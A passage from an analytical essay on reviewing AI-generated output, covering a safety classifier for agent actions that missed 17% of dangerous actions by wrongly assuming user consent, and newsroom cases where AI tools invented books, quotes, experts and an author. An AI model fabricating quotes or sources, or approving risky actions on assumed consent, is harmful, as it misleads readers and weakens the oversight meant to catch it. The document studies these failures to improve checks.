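According to Axon's *FAQ* (2025), the company compares Draft One's drafts with the reports officers submit to learn how accurate the drafts are. An error that the officer didn't notice would presumably count as accurate text. EFF found that the program doesn't keep its drafts, so a police department can't easily check this for itself. The shop should keep every draft, including those that failed a check, at least until it has verified a sample.

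Before retraining the gate, someone should compare the overridden fields with the data sheets and correct the labels. The training set should also include verified fields that the gate passed, since overrides contain no examples of errors the gate missed. The shop should then test the new gate on known errors left out of the training set.

Even a careful test set can leave out the problems that people miss. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so the set can't include any that nobody noticed. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the 17% miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

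In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. A gate that is given earlier overrides could make the same mistake, so the shop should give it a reviewer's decision about a page only when it is checking that page.

### Published errors that somebody was expected to catch

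In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Two-thirds of them didn't exist, according to VICE. The freelance writer had used AI for the list and hadn't double-checked it, Fortune (2025) reports. The distributor King Features sold the supplement to the Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer. It said the writer hadn't disclosed using AI, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*.

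Nobody at the Sun-Times reviewed the supplement. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes a vice president of the paper's owner, who said the company had assumed King Features had an editorial process because the material came from a newspaper publisher. The company said it would start requiring its own review.

So many of the titles were fake that looking up two at random would have turned up at least one fake 90% of the time, and looking up three would have done so 98% of the time. The writer could have done this in a few minutes, but King Features was the best place for an independent check because a check there would have protected both newspapers.

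The Washington Post's failure in December 2025 was different, because its tests had found the problem before the launch. The paper released AI-generated podcasts tailored to each listener. Tani reports that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed to meet the paper's standards in three rounds of testing. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much, but the product team still recommended releasing the podcasts with a label saying they could contain errors.

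Washington Post staff found invented and misattributed quotes within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. Testers had been told to fail scripts when in doubt, so the failure rates in their tests probably overstate the problem. But even if half the failures were false alarms, at least a third of the scripts would have been unfit to publish.

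The Washington Post could have prevented the invented and misattributed quotes when it decided to release the podcast, a decision that in effect overrode a failed check for every future episode. A person can't review a separate podcast for every listener, but software could have compared each quotation with the original article and blocked any script containing a quotation that didn't match. That would have caught the invented quotes, though not all the misattributed ones. OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reports that a note in the app instead advised listeners to check the podcast against its sources. This left the review to people who were probably listening because they didn't want to read the articles.

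*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, reports that in May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article with quotes and experts that an AI tool had made up. Someone had used the tool to summarise quotes from an earlier article, but the input didn't include that article, so the tool invented them. Software could have caught the missing article before the AI wrote anything. Berlingske bans AI from writing articles and requires a journalist to process whatever its AI tools produce. Its editor-in-chief said both rules had clearly been broken.

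A simple test for a missing source would have stopped the summary. Later, an editor could have checked one of the quotes against the earlier article. Instead, the newspaper removed a seven-paragraph section after publication, corrected two other quotes and suspended the journalist.

Sometimes the text shows that nobody read it properly. In April 2026 the website Space Daily published an article that opened with a chatbot's announcement that it had all the sources it needed and would now write the article. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that the site's owner, Brown Brothers Media, had also invented a NASA engineer as an author. The company later said that human editors now review and approve its articles before publication. The April article predates that statement and so doesn't disprove it, but Tobitt notes that the company's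 sites still appeared to be publishing fully AI-generated pieces.

Such leftovers act as accidental planted errors, since almost anyone who read the opening sentence would have removed it. They have also appeared in The Telegraph and in a Facebook post by Bristol Live, so even established newsrooms can miss them. A word list with phrases such as "let me write the article" would stop many of them before publication. The publisher should still record each one the list catches, because a leftover that a reviewer approved is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read the page.
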